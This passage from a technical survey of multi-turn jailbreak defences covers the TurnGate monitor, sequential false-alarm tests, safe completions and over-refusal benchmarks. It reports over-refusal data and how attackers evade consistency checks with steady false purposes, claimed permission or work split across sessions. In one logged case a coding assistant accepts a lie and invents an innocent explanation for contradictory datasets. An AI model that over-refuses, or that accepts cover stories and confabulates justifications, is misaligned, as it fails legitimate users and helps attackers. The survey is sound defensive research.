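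SafeDream's baseline could also cause many false alarms in long conversations. Page's method works over long periods only if the sum drifts downwards while the user is harmless, but SafeDream's baseline equals the harmless average, so the sum doesn't drift in either direction. If the variation between turns is random and normally distributed, the average sum for a harmless user is roughly four times as high after 50 turns as after five. This matters little for conversations of about five turns, the average length in XGuard-Train.

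### Why dependence between turns breaks the guarantees

Wald's formula adds the evidence from each turn as if it were new, which is correct if the turns are independent given whether the user is an attacker. Yan and colleagues cite a 1986 proof that Page's method detects a change fastest for a given rate of false alarms. That proof also assumes independent observations, with known distributions.

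Turns in a conversation are rarely independent, because people stay on the same subject and each message responds to the previous reply. Many detectors increase this dependence. SafeDream, for example, calculates each risk estimate from the whole conversation so far, so one suspicious message can raise the estimate at every later turn. The cumulative sum then counts the same message repeatedly.

Suppose 30% of attackers and 10% of harmless users say something suspicious in their first message, so the likelihood ratio for such a message is 3. If the detector rereads the whole conversation at each of five turns and counts the same evidence every time, Wald's test multiplies the five ratios together and gets $3^5 = 243$. This exceeds the limit of 90 for a false positive rate of about 1%, so the test declares an attack. But the correct ratio is still 3, because the user has given only one piece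 of evidence. Every harmless user who sent such a message gets flagged, so the actual false positive rate is 10%.

Weaker dependence causes the same problem to a lesser degree. If ten scores each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their sum is

$$\sigma\sqrt{10\,(1 + 9 \times 0.5)} \approx 7.4\sigma$$

instead of $3.2\sigma$ for independent scores. Totals far above the average are then much more common among harmless users than a threshold based on independence allows for.

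#### Tests that allow for dependence

One solution is to compare the probabilities of the entire sequence:

$$M_t = \frac{p_1(x_1, \dots, x_t)}{p_0(x_1, \dots, x_t)}$$

In the example, repeating the same evidence wouldn't change this ratio, because a repeat is certain once the first value is known. If the probabilities are exact, the probability that a harmless conversation ever reaches $M_t \ge 1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however long the conversation lasts. A threshold of 100 therefore keeps the false positive rate to at most 1%.

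In practice, the designer has to estimate the ratio from labelled conversations. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested an existing method that estimates it by training a separate classifier for each turn. When the method was used to flag wrong answers in one set of mathematical solutions, its false alarm rates exceeded the guaranteed limits of 5% and 10%. The theorem still holds for the true ratio, but errors in the estimate can break the guarantee.

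Schirmer and colleagues propose a simpler method that sets one threshold from whole conversations. It needs a collection of harmless conversations that resemble future ones. For each, the designer records the most suspicious score at any turn. With $n$ harmless conversations, of which $j$ would cause an alarm, the chosen threshold has to satisfy

$$\frac{j + 1}{n + 1} \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable false positive rate. With 199 conversations and a limit of 5%, the threshold can flag at most nine of them. The turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way, because the method treats each conversation as a single observation. The guarantee applies on average over possible collections, and a stricter version of the method makes it hold with high probability for the collection actually used.

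Schirmer and colleagues compared these methods on conversations between red teamers and a chat model, using Llama Guard to score the whole conversation so far at each turn. All the methods kept false alarms within the chosen limits. A variant of the sequential test found more of the harmful conversations than any other method, but the simple threshold raised alarms earlier. Every method found fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations, which Schirmer and colleagues attribute to the quality of Llama Guard's scores. The "safe" conversations in this test were failed red-team attempts, so the false alarm rates may not apply to ordinary users.

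The simple threshold does so well partly because each score already takes the earlier turns into account, so adding the scores together counts old evidence again and gains little. Accumulating scores makes more sense when each one covers only the newest turn, as Corll's does.

The same procedure could set the thresholds for TCA or any other running score. A designer would compute the score on a collection of harmless conversations, record the highest value in each, and choose a threshold that few of them reach. The threshold would then be based on a measured false positive rate instead of a guess, but that rate would hold only for users like those in the collection. If the collection has mostly short conversations and real users talk for 50 turns, their scores have more chances to cross the threshold, and the guarantee no longer applies.

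## Using the model's reply to decide when to intervene

A well-chosen threshold limits how many harmless conversations a defence interrupts, but it doesn't ensure that attacks are interrupted at the right moment. In conversation A, about door locks, a block at the second request would also stop the user in B, who has sent the same two messages but wants a better lock. A block after the fourth turn would come too late, because the user would already have the instructions. The defence may even need to intervene before any explicit request. If the second reply had explained how to open every common type of lock, the burglar would only need to learn which type the neighbour has, and the third reply would complete the plan.

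A defence that reads only the user's messages can't detect this last case, because it depends on what the chat model wrote. A defence can instead read each reply before the user receives it, as Guida and colleagues' output gate does. BIID infers an intention backwards from the reply. TurnGate, a monitor that Shen, Wei and colleagues introduced in *One Turn Too Late* (2026), uses the reply to look for one particular turn.

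### The closure turn

At turn $t$ the chat model writes a candidate reply $\tilde r_t$, and TurnGate reads it together with the history and the new message:

$$x_t = (H_{t-1},\, q_t,\, \tilde r_t)$$

TurnGate then either passes the reply to the user or blocks it. If it blocks the reply, the user receives a refusal and the conversation ends, which Shen and colleagues describe as a simplification.

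Let $g$ be a harmful objective, and let $\mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g)$ be 1 if the information in $x_t$ is enough for a capable person to achieve $g$, and 0 otherwise. The closure turn is the first turn at which delivering the reply would make the conversation sufficient:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\,\}$$

If no turn qualifies or the conversation is harmless, $t^* = \infty$. The table applies the definition to B and to three versions of A in which the user sends the same messages.

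| Conversation | The model's replies | Closure turn |
|---|---|---|
| A | General explanations at first, then the neighbour's likely lock, then steps for opening it | 4 |
| A, detailed second reply | How to open each common type at turn 2, the neighbour's likely lock at turn 3 | 3 |
| A, cautious replies | General explanations, no guess about the neighbour's lock, no steps | None |
| B | General explanations, an assessment of the user's own lock, a better model | None |

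Suppose the second reply in B had also explained how to open each common type of lock. The user would know enough to burgle a flat with a weak lock, but B would still have no closure turn, because its user has no harmful objective. The definition depends on the user's purpose as well as the information in the replies. TurnGate doesn't receive $g$ when it decides, so it has to learn from examples which conversations probably belong to attackers.

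Another difficulty is that "capable" doesn't specify how much the attacker already knows. An experienced locksmith might need only the type of lock, or nothing at all. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the closure turn depends on this prior knowledge and on which model judges sufficiency, and they treat their labels as estimates.

### How the dataset labels the turn

Shen and colleagues built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) from 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests about chemistry and cybersecurity, which they took from an existing collection. For each harmful request, an attacking program explored many conversations with GPT-5.2. It sent a question and, depending on the reply, either continued or returned to an earlier point to try something else. After each reply, a judge model, given the objective, decided whether the conversation contained enough information to achieve it. The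 search stopped at the first turn where it did, and that turn was labelled $t^*$. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked that the information was sufficient at that turn and insufficient one turn earlier.

The harmless conversations come from a similar search, which starts from requests with the same technical vocabulary and continues until the replies fully answer them. With 20 conversations per request, MTID has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations. Shen and colleagues split the original requests between training and testing, so a monitor can't score well by memorizing an objective.

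Every harmful conversation ends at its closure turn, so a monitor that misses that turn can't intervene later. The harmless labels are less reliable, because they follow the purpose of the original request, and Shen and colleagues describe no check on whether the replies contain dangerous information. In one example, the original request is for a definition of drug trafficking, and the simulated user eventually asks about blind spots in border enforcement. MTID counts a block at any turn of this conversation as a false alarm, though a cautious human reviewer might well think a block at the last turn was justified.

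### Training and rewards

TurnGate is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and its output is a single token that means pass or block. In the first stage of training, the model learns from turns labelled with the correct action, and mistakes with larger consequences count for more. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn higher rewards. These are the rewards for each action:

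| Situation | Pass | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, before the closure turn | $+u_{\text{ben}}$ | $-c_{\text{early}}(1-\phi)$ |
| Attack, at the closure turn | $-c_{\text{miss}}$ | $+u_{\text{hit}}$ |
| Harmless conversation, any turn | $+u_{\text{ben}}$ | $-c_{\text{fp}}$ |

The constants $u$ and $c$ set the size of each reward and penalty. The term $\phi$ gives partial credit for a block that comes slightly early. Shen and colleagues' main comparison uses $\phi = t/t^*$. In conversation A, where closure comes at turn 4, a block at turn 3 therefore gets a credit of 0.75 and a block at turn 2 gets 0.5. A stricter version squares the fraction, and the strictest gives no credit for early blocks.

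### Detection, timing and over-refusal

Shen and colleagues compared TurnGate with guard models, prompted language models and other versions of Qwen3-4B trained on the same data. The table shows seven of the monitors.

| Monitor | Reads the candidate reply | Harmless conversations passed | Attacks blocked at closure | Attacks blocked early | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | Yes | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
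| First training stage only | Yes | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Trained on whole-conversation labels | Yes | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, simple prompt | Yes | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Sequential Monitor | No | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, Intention Analysis | No | 75.2% | 20.3% | 17.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

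TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the attacks in time, but about half of those blocks were premature. Judging from the published scores, a premature block came, on average, a little under halfway to the closure turn. TurnGate also interrupted 16.6% of the harmless conversations. These were deliberately difficult, so the rate should be lower for ordinary users, but 16.6% is high for people who regularly ask about chemistry or security.

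The turn labels matter because the version trained on whole-conversation labels blocked early and often. It missed few attacks but stopped 39.1% of the harmless conversations. Reinforcement learning, the second training stage, reduced misses by 20.2 percentage points compared with the first stage. Of that reduction, 13.1 points became early blocks and only 7.1 became blocks at the right turn. The second stage therefore improved detection more than timing, and it barely affected harmless users.

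It is harder to tell how much TurnGate gains in practice from reading the reply. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it could read the reply than when it acted as Sequential Monitor, which reads only the user's messages. But its instructions also differed. Under the simple prompt, it had to judge whether the current exchange produces harmful content, while as Sequential Monitor it had to judge whether the messages together lead towards a malicious goal. Shen and colleagues don't report results for a version of TurnGate trained without the reply, which would be the informative comparison. Their argument from the definition is still sound. The three versions of A contain identical messages but close at turn 4, at turn 3 or never, so no monitor that reads only the messages could time all three correctly.

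TurnGate was less effective against an attacker that could respond to its blocks. With the smallest budget of attempts, the attacker succeeded on 26% of objectives. With five times that budget, it succeeded on just under 68%, compared with about 77% against Intention Analysis. The attacker can return to an earlier point after a block, so each block stops only one route.

The monitor was also less accurate outside the subject it was trained on. After training on chemistry alone, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. When trained on cybersecurity and tested on chemistry, it missed 41.2%, up from 11.8%. The share of missed attacks more than doubled in both cases, though Shen and colleagues call the overall decline moderate. Recognising that someone has enough information probably requires knowledge of the field.

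TurnGate adds little computation because its model is small. But it needs the complete reply first, so a service that normally shows replies word by word would have to make users wait.

### Training with shorter rewards

In the original training method, the signal for a decision at one turn includes the rewards from every later turn. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested whether this is necessary. They replaced the full sum with one that extends at most $K$ turns ahead:

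$$A_i^{(K)} = \sum_{j=i}^{\min(i+K,\,T)} r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$ and $T$ is the last turn. With $K = 0$, only the reward from the current turn counts. Wei and colleagues trained eight versions with different values of $K$, all from the same first-stage model with the same data and settings.

Wei and colleagues scored each version by the harmonic mean of the share of harmless conversations passed and the average credit for blocking attacks on time. When all versions used a blocking threshold of 0.5, longer reward windows generally gave better results. The differences almost disappeared when they chose the best threshold for each version on separate validation conversations. The version with no later rewards ($K = 0$) then scored 0.661, and the version with all of them scored 0.664. Their AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, were 0.810 and 0.809. Longer windows had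 mostly changed the scale of the monitor's scores, since the best threshold was 0.34 with no later rewards and 0.46 with all of them.

Every version of the monitor still read the complete dialogue at every turn, and only the training signal became shorter, so the experiment doesn't show that a monitor can ignore old messages. Testing how much history detection requires would mean removing early turns from the monitor's input, which the experiment did not do.

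Even the shortest signal contains information about the whole conversation. The reward for blocking at turn 3 depends on whether closure comes at turn 3, at turn 5 or never, which the judge determined from the accumulated dialogue. When each turn's reward already identifies the right action, later rewards add little. The result might be different if the only reward came at the end of the conversation. It also comes from one dataset and one random seed, and the conversations were recorded, so the attacker couldn't react to a block.

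The experiment is still useful for training such a monitor. Rewards from the current turn are simpler to use and seem to be enough when turn labels exist. The experiment also shows that comparing training methods at one fixed threshold can make a method look better than it is.

### Judging the purpose or the output

TurnGate's definition needs a harmful objective, but a defence could give the user's objective much less weight and ask mainly what the reply would enable. OpenAI takes this approach with "safe completions", which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier training taught OpenAI's models to decide whether a request deserved an answer or a refusal. The newer training scores each reply for safety, $s$, and helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

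$$r = h \cdot s$$

A fully helpful but clearly dangerous reply scores 0. A safe reply that helps with part of the task might score 0.6, which encourages the model to give whatever help is safe. For illicit behaviour, the standard is "meaningful facilitation", meaning that the reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act.

The best argument for this approach is that users can hide their purpose, so a defence that relies on judging purpose is weak against those who lie well. Yuan and colleagues compare two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained with refusals, fully answered the one phrased as an engineering problem and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. An attacker gains nothing from a cover story if the reply is safe whoever receives it.

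In a controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for a model trained to refuse, and found its replies more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. These tests didn't focus on gradual jailbreaks, so they provide little evidence about harm that builds up over several replies.

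Decomposition is one argument for judging the user's purpose, since every reply may be safe for anyone to read and only the objective connects them. Judging purpose also helps harmless users. A rule that considers only the output has to treat a hobbyist and a burglar alike, so either both get instructions for a particular lock or neither does. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) provides some evidence that considering purpose also improves judgement. It reports that safety classifiers become more accurate when their training includes the intent behind a request.

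A supporter of judging outputs could reply that the defence should assess everything the model has provided so far, as TurnGate does, which would deal with decomposition inside one conversation without guessing at motives. But information can only be judged sufficient for a particular purpose. A chemistry course gives students enough knowledge to do various harmful things, and a monitor that didn't account for how likely they were to do them would block the course. OpenAI's policy also takes some account of purpose. If a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

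A simple calculation shows where each consideration matters most. Let $p$ be the probability that the user has a harmful purpose, $H$ the extra harm if such a user receives the reply, and $B$ the loss if a harmless user doesn't. Withholding the reply is better when

$$pH > (1-p)B, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

In the earlier example with made-up numbers, the probability of burglary after a suspicious request was about 5%, so withholding the answer is justified only if the harm $H$ is more than 19 times the loss. The harm from instructions for a common lock might not be that large, so better evidence about purpose could change the decision. For a detailed method for making a biological weapon, $H$ is so large that even a probability of one in 100,000 may be enough to justify withholding it, and an innocent explanation hardly matters. The case for judging outputs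 is therefore strongest for the most dangerous subjects, and purpose deserves more weight when the possible harm is moderate.

### Warning, asking, limiting and blocking

The calculation allows only sending or withholding the reply. A defence has other options, which are most useful before closure, when the user's purpose is unclear and the user doesn't yet have enough to do harm. The system can send a withheld reply later, but it can't take back one it has sent.

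A block at the closure turn gives the most protection, but it also disrupts a harmless user the most. The disruption depends partly on what the user sees. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model to add an explanation and constructive alternatives. The disruption also depends on whether the system withholds one reply or, like TurnGate, ends the conversation.

A warning barely inconveniences harmless users, but if the system still sends the full reply, the attacker gets everything they asked for. A warning at the closure turn would be almost useless. An earlier one might discourage someone who hasn't yet decided to do harm. Kulkarni and Namer's system warns users at intermediate scores, but they don't report whether the warnings change what users do next.

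A clarifying question delays the decision by one turn and can make the answer much better. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, simulated users with harmless purposes whose first request looked harmful. Across 14 models, the first reply provided between 10.5% and 37.6% of the information the user needed. When the user explained the purpose, the total rose to between 37.0% and 75.2%. Users who only complained, rephrased the request or made small talk got much less.

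The explanations made the models' replies more harmful, by an amount that varied greatly between models. Zheng and colleagues rated the most harmful reply in each conversation from 1 to 5, where 4 or more means harmful. When users gave an explanation, the average rose from 2.1 to 2.7 for GPT-5.4 and from 3.1 to 3.9 for DeepSeek V3.1. The simulated users volunteered their explanations, so the study doesn't test whether a model would ask good questions. The explanations were also all honest, so it doesn't test what happens when a user lies, as a burglar might about whose lock it is.

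A limited answer depends less on the user's honesty. Miah and colleagues trained TRACE to give one at its middle risk level, and penalised it for refusing outright there. Users seem to like this option. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 people rated language models' replies and preferred partial help, whatever the motive behind the request.

But a vague answer can still be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on single requests that could serve either a good or a bad purpose. A judge model rated 58% of the general answers as unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct answers. A general answer can still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy. When the models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, only 19% of the answers were rated unsafe. The models chose their own style of answer, so they may have given general answers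 to riskier requests, but the difference between 58% and 19% is large.

Uppaal and colleagues also found that models, GPT-5.4 in particular, often gave unsafe answers to requests even though they could recognise, when asked separately, that those requests needed limits. A system that decides on a limited answer should therefore check the draft before sending it. In conversation A, the reply to the fourth request could explain how to contact the neighbour, the building manager or a locksmith who checks for permission. That would be enough for someone who had promised to water the neighbour's plants and lost the key, but of little use to a burglar.

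## False alarms in ordinary conversations

A chat service runs its consistency check on everyone, and most people who change direction in a conversation have an innocent reason. They finish with one subject and start another, or they begin with a vague goal and work out what they want after reading a few replies. Their follow-up questions are usually narrower than their first one. Someone planning a garden may ask about soil types, then about a particular shrub, and then whether that shrub is poisonous to dogs.

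People who work on dual-use subjects are easier to mistake for attackers, because their honest questions can come in the same order as an attacker's. A nurse might ask how a painkiller works, then what the highest safe dose is, then how quickly an overdose damages the liver. These questions move towards harm in roughly the way the direction test is designed to detect, but a nurse may need all three answers. A network administrator might ask how a security flaw works, whether the company's server has it and how to test for it, much like the user in conversation B, who wants to know whether their own door lock is weak.

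### How often users change their goals

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of more than a million real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt, with clarification or feedback | 26.51% |
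| Same request again, with nothing added | 4.77% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

New requests therefore make up about 55% of the messages after the first, or roughly 1.5 per multi-turn conversation. These figures overstate how often goals change, because they include substantial rewordings of the original request as well as new topics. Even so, a defence that treated every new request as a warning sign would flag a large share of harmless users.

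After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts with clarification or feedback, so people in long conversations mostly refine a single task. A check that compares neighbouring turns for agreement would probably cause most of its false alarms early, when users are still switching tasks, while a check that misclassifies narrower requests as escalation would cause more of them late.

Most conversations in these logs are short, with an average of 2.54 turns in WildChat. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a newer collection, has a median of eight turns, compared with two in WildChat, but it seems to count the user's message and the reply separately, so its median is probably four turns as defined here. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that longer conversations are associated with tasks that need repeated clarification or refinement, such as learning and seeking advice. Honest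 users therefore often explain themselves gradually in long conversations, where a cross-turn check has the most chances to make a mistake.

Mishra and colleagues compared 750 attacks from CoSafe with 132 ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, each with three user messages. Their hand-weighted score, which includes semantic drift, had an AUROC of 0.083, meaning that an ordinary conversation nearly always scored higher than an attack. They attribute this to the variety of topics in the ordinary conversations.

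### From turns to conversations

Suppose each harmless turn has a probability $q$ of causing a false flag, independently of the others. The probability of at least one false flag in $n$ turns is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.01$, this gives the following results.

| Turns in the conversation | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% |

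If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations. To reduce the share of conversations affected to 1%, the check could wrongly flag only about one turn in 2,000.

Treating false flags as independent across turns is a strong assumption. At a false-flag rate of 1% per turn, the share of 20-turn conversations flagged could be anywhere from 1%, if the same conversations are flagged at every turn, to 20%, if no conversation is flagged more than once. A detector that rereads the whole transcript at each turn tends to repeat its mistakes, so it flags fewer conversations than independence would predict but interrupts some users repeatedly. Testers need to count flagged conversations directly, because the per-turn rate alone isn't enough to predict what users will experience.

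### When attacks are rare

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and that a detector has a recall of 90.7% and a false positive rate of 3.6%, which are SpecGuard's results on SafeMTData. The base rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption. In 100,000 conversations, the detector would produce these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 91 | 3,596 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 96,304 |

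The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.907}{0.001 \times 0.907 + 0.999 \times 0.036} \approx 0.025$$

The detector catches nine attacks in ten, but only about 2.5% of its alarms in ordinary conversations are correct, because attacks are rare there. With the same error rates, about 97% of alarms would be correct on Li, Chen and colleagues' test set, where 1,680 of the 2,834 conversations were attacks.

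The true base rate isn't known and presumably differs a lot between services. If one in 100 conversations were an attack, about 20% of the alarms would be correct. If one in 10,000 were, about 0.25% would be correct. Mishra and colleagues searched 200,000 English WildChat conversations and found 59 that escalated according to moderation labels, or about one in 3,400. At that rate, 0.7% of the alarms would be correct. But moderation labels probably miss politely worded attacks, so this count may be too low.

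The false positive rate is also uncertain. SpecGuard raises an alarm only when the chat model has given substantive help, so it may rarely flag people who ask about recipes or spreadsheets. But on the English part of SafeDialBench, its false positive rate was 10.7% and its recall was 96.9%. At those rates, if one in 1,000 conversations were an attack, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct.

#### Blocking or looking again

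If the service blocked every flagged conversation in the main example, it would interrupt about 40 harmless conversations for each attack it stopped. Under the earlier rule for withholding a reply, blocking them all is worthwhile only if helping an attacker does more than about 40 times as much harm as turning away a harmless user. Most questions about locks probably don't meet that condition.

The alarm is much more useful as a trigger for a second check. It narrows 100,000 conversations to 3,687, which contain 91 of the 100 attacks. As a made-up example, suppose a slower second check confirms 90% of those attacks and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless conversations. It would confirm about 82 attacks and 72 harmless conversations, so slightly more than half of its alarms would be correct. It might do worse in practice, because every harmless conversation it receives has already been flagged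 as suspicious.

A single check would need its false positive rate to fall from 3.6% to about 0.08% to reach the same accuracy. Two imperfect checks may be easier to build than one that good, provided they make different mistakes. A service with a million conversations a day would still get about 37,000 first-stage alarms daily, so the second check would usually have to be another model, with people reviewing only some of the cases it confirms. While a flagged conversation is being checked, the system has to hold back the reply or give a limited answer.

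### When earlier messages clear a harmless user

A longer conversation history gives a detector more chances to be wrong, but it can also explain a message that looks alarming by itself. The best direct evidence comes from Qiu and Li, whose detector, Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference (JDPI), measures a text's distance from clusters of harmful and harmless examples.

Qiu and Li's multi-turn test set has 896 conversations, of which 63.39% are harmful, 18.75% are completely harmless, and 17.86% contain harmful or toxic words but have a harmless goal. They ran the detector after every user message, once with only the newest message and once with all the user's messages so far, and counted a conversation as flagged if any turn raised an alarm. The counts in the table were calculated from Qiu and Li's percentages.

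| Conversations | Number | Flagged from the newest message | Flagged from all messages so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 568 | 532 (93.66%) | 544 (95.77%) |
| Harmless, ordinary words | 168 | 48 (28.57%) | 0 (0%) |
| Harmless, alarming words | 160 | 120 (75.00%) | 72 (45.00%) |

Adding the history reduced the false positive rate from 51.22% to 21.95% and the share of missed attacks from 6.34% to 4.23%. Changing the threshold alone couldn't have reduced both. Adding the history cleared all 48 wrongly flagged users whose wording was ordinary, and 48 of the 120 whose wording was alarming.

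The reduction in false alarms seems fairly robust. Qiu and Li tested six versions of the detector, saved at different points in training. The earliest flagged every conversation, with or without history. In the other five, history reduced the false positive rate by 10 to 33 percentage points. History had a less reliable effect on missed attacks, which fell in three of those five versions and rose in two.

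But the conversations are artificial. The attacks spread a word-substitution code over several turns, so history probably helps more here than it would if every message were clear. The threshold was set using complete prompts, which may also have favoured the full history. And a false positive rate of 21.95% is far too high for automatic blocking, particularly because all the mistakes affect people who use alarming words. Nurses and security researchers use such words every day, so the rate can be low on average across all users but very high for a few professions.

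#### More context can also make refusals worse

In *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model act as a fraud analyst, reading messages over up to four rounds and choosing to reject, ask a question or comply. In one condition, the model received only the conversation. In two others, it also received a structured summary from a separate network, with a risk score and facts about the sender, the organisation and their connections. In one of these two, the summary also described how the risk had changed over time.

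| Context given to the model | Harmless conversations rejected in the first round | Rejected by the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 21.25% | 36.25% |
| With summary | 71.25% | 88.75% |
| With summary and changes over time | 53.75% | 83.75% |

The summaries did help against fraud, cutting the model's compliance in replayed fraud conversations from 7.5% to zero. But with summaries, the model also rejected more than 80% of harmless senders, which a test containing only fraud would have missed. The main results combine two models, two ways of splitting the data and 20 cases for each combination, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but these differences are much too large to be due to chance.

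In a follow-up with one small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and 160 cases in each of two data splits, most of the extra rejections came from having the risk fields in the prompt at all, and fewer from the scores the separate network put in them. The version that tracks changes gave harmless cases an average risk score of only about 0.07, but the model still rejected 87% to 89% of them. When Jiang and colleagues replaced these low scores with high ones from fraud cases, the rejection rate rose to about 98%. Telling the model not to reject routine messages without direct evidence of fraud reduced rejections in one setting from 85% to 70%.

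This doesn't contradict Qiu and Li's result, because all three conditions in the table included the conversation history. The extra context was a risk assessment, not more of what the user had said. Without a summary, the model rejected 46% of harmless cases when it received a single message and 36% when it received the conversation round by round. This weakly agrees with JDPI, although the confidence intervals overlap.

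The fraud task also differs from jailbreak detection, because the model is judging whether a sender is trying to deceive someone. Still, the result is a concern for any design that gives a judge model a list of earlier intents and risk scores, since the list may make the judge more suspicious even when every entry is reassuring. A designer can check for this by running the judge on harmless conversations with and without the list.

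### Testing refusals over several turns

Researchers still usually test over-refusal with single-message sets such as XSTest, even for defences designed for conversations. Guida and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. On such a set, a cross-turn check that never flags anyone can get the same score as one that flags every second turn.

Single-prompt tests are also becoming less informative about the chat models themselves. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found that the classic over-refusal sets were close to saturated. A low refusal rate on those sets therefore no longer distinguishes models very well.

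A few multi-turn tests made up of harmless prompts exist. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes MS-XSB, which has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. Every prompt is safe within its scenario but often looks unsafe outside it, such as an ethics course question about a moral dilemma that involves killing. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts in a companion set of single messages, but it fully answered only a little over 60% of the multi-turn prompts.

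This gap is hard to interpret. The test supplies the scenario at the first turn, and after that the model sees only the newest prompt and up to four of its own recent replies. By turn 20 it may have no description of the scenario left, so a refusal may be a reasonable response to missing information. The 20 prompts are also independent, so MS-XSB doesn't test what happens when a user gradually refines one goal.

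CarryOnBench, the set of simulated conversations that Zheng and colleagues used to study clarification, is closer to the test a consistency check needs. It contains 5,970 conversations built from 398 requests that look harmful but have harmless purposes. At least two of three annotators judged 82% of a sample of the simulated messages to be natural. The benchmark measures whether a model's suspicion can fall after the user explains a request. Single-turn tests give the same score to a model that never reconsiders a refusal and one that helps after an explanation, but CarryOnBench scores them very differently. THRD's permanent refusal would do badly because no explanation could reverse it.

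CarryOnBench starts with the alarming request, but a gradual jailbreak builds up to it, so a test of false alarms also needs harmless users who work up to a sensitive question, like the ones Belaire and colleagues simulated. Miah and colleagues built such conversations to train TRACE by taking a harmless but sensitive prompt and writing up to three earlier turns that escalate towards it. The same method could produce a test set if the tester kept its prompts separate from the training data.

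Simulated users can't replace real ones when measuring false alarms. Sheta and colleagues' threshold flagged few synthetic harmless conversations but most of the real ones. Mishra and colleagues used about 1,000 real ShareGPT conversations with two to 16 user messages, and their detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on where the threshold came from. This sample was still easier than ordinary traffic because they had removed conversations with known unsafe keywords, and the harmless users a detector is most likely to flag are those who discuss dangerous subjects for good reasons.

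A small test can't show that a detector's false positive rate is very low. If a detector raises no false alarms in $n$ randomly chosen harmless conversations, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. A detector with a perfect score on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts could therefore still have a false positive rate of 1.2%. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, more than nine in ten of that detector's alarms would be false, even if it caught every attack. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

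## How a deliberate adversary can escape a consistency check

Unlike a nurse or a network administrator who sets off a false alarm, a deliberate adversary is trying to mislead the consistency check. The adversary chooses what to reveal, when to reveal it and from which account, while the check can compare only the messages it receives. Some of the check's weaknesses would therefore remain even if the analyser interpreted every message correctly.

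The best evidence of what real attackers do comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Talos, Cisco's threat research group. Talos collected logs of prompts that coding assistants had left on attackers' computers. Most of the time, the attackers claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Splitting risky work between sessions and files also worked. The attackers used no sophisticated disguises. Talos gives no success rates, and the logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so it's unclear how often these methods fail or what more careful attackers do.

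### A false purpose that stays the same

The burglar in conversation A, about door locks, reveals the plan by mentioning that the neighbour is out. A burglar who claimed to manage the building could ask about its locks and keep to that story throughout. The conversation would pass all three consistency tests, because the requests would agree with each other, they would fit the stated purpose, and the apparent objective would stay harmless.

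In one case in the logs, a user was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model at first described the plan as close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up. After the user claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of his own site, the model reversed its assessment and made up an innocent explanation for why the datasets had other companies' names. Elsewhere in the logs, the user had described those datasets as other companies' audiences. A check for contradictions could have exposed the lie if it had access to those messages, but it would miss a lie that conflicted with nothing in the record.

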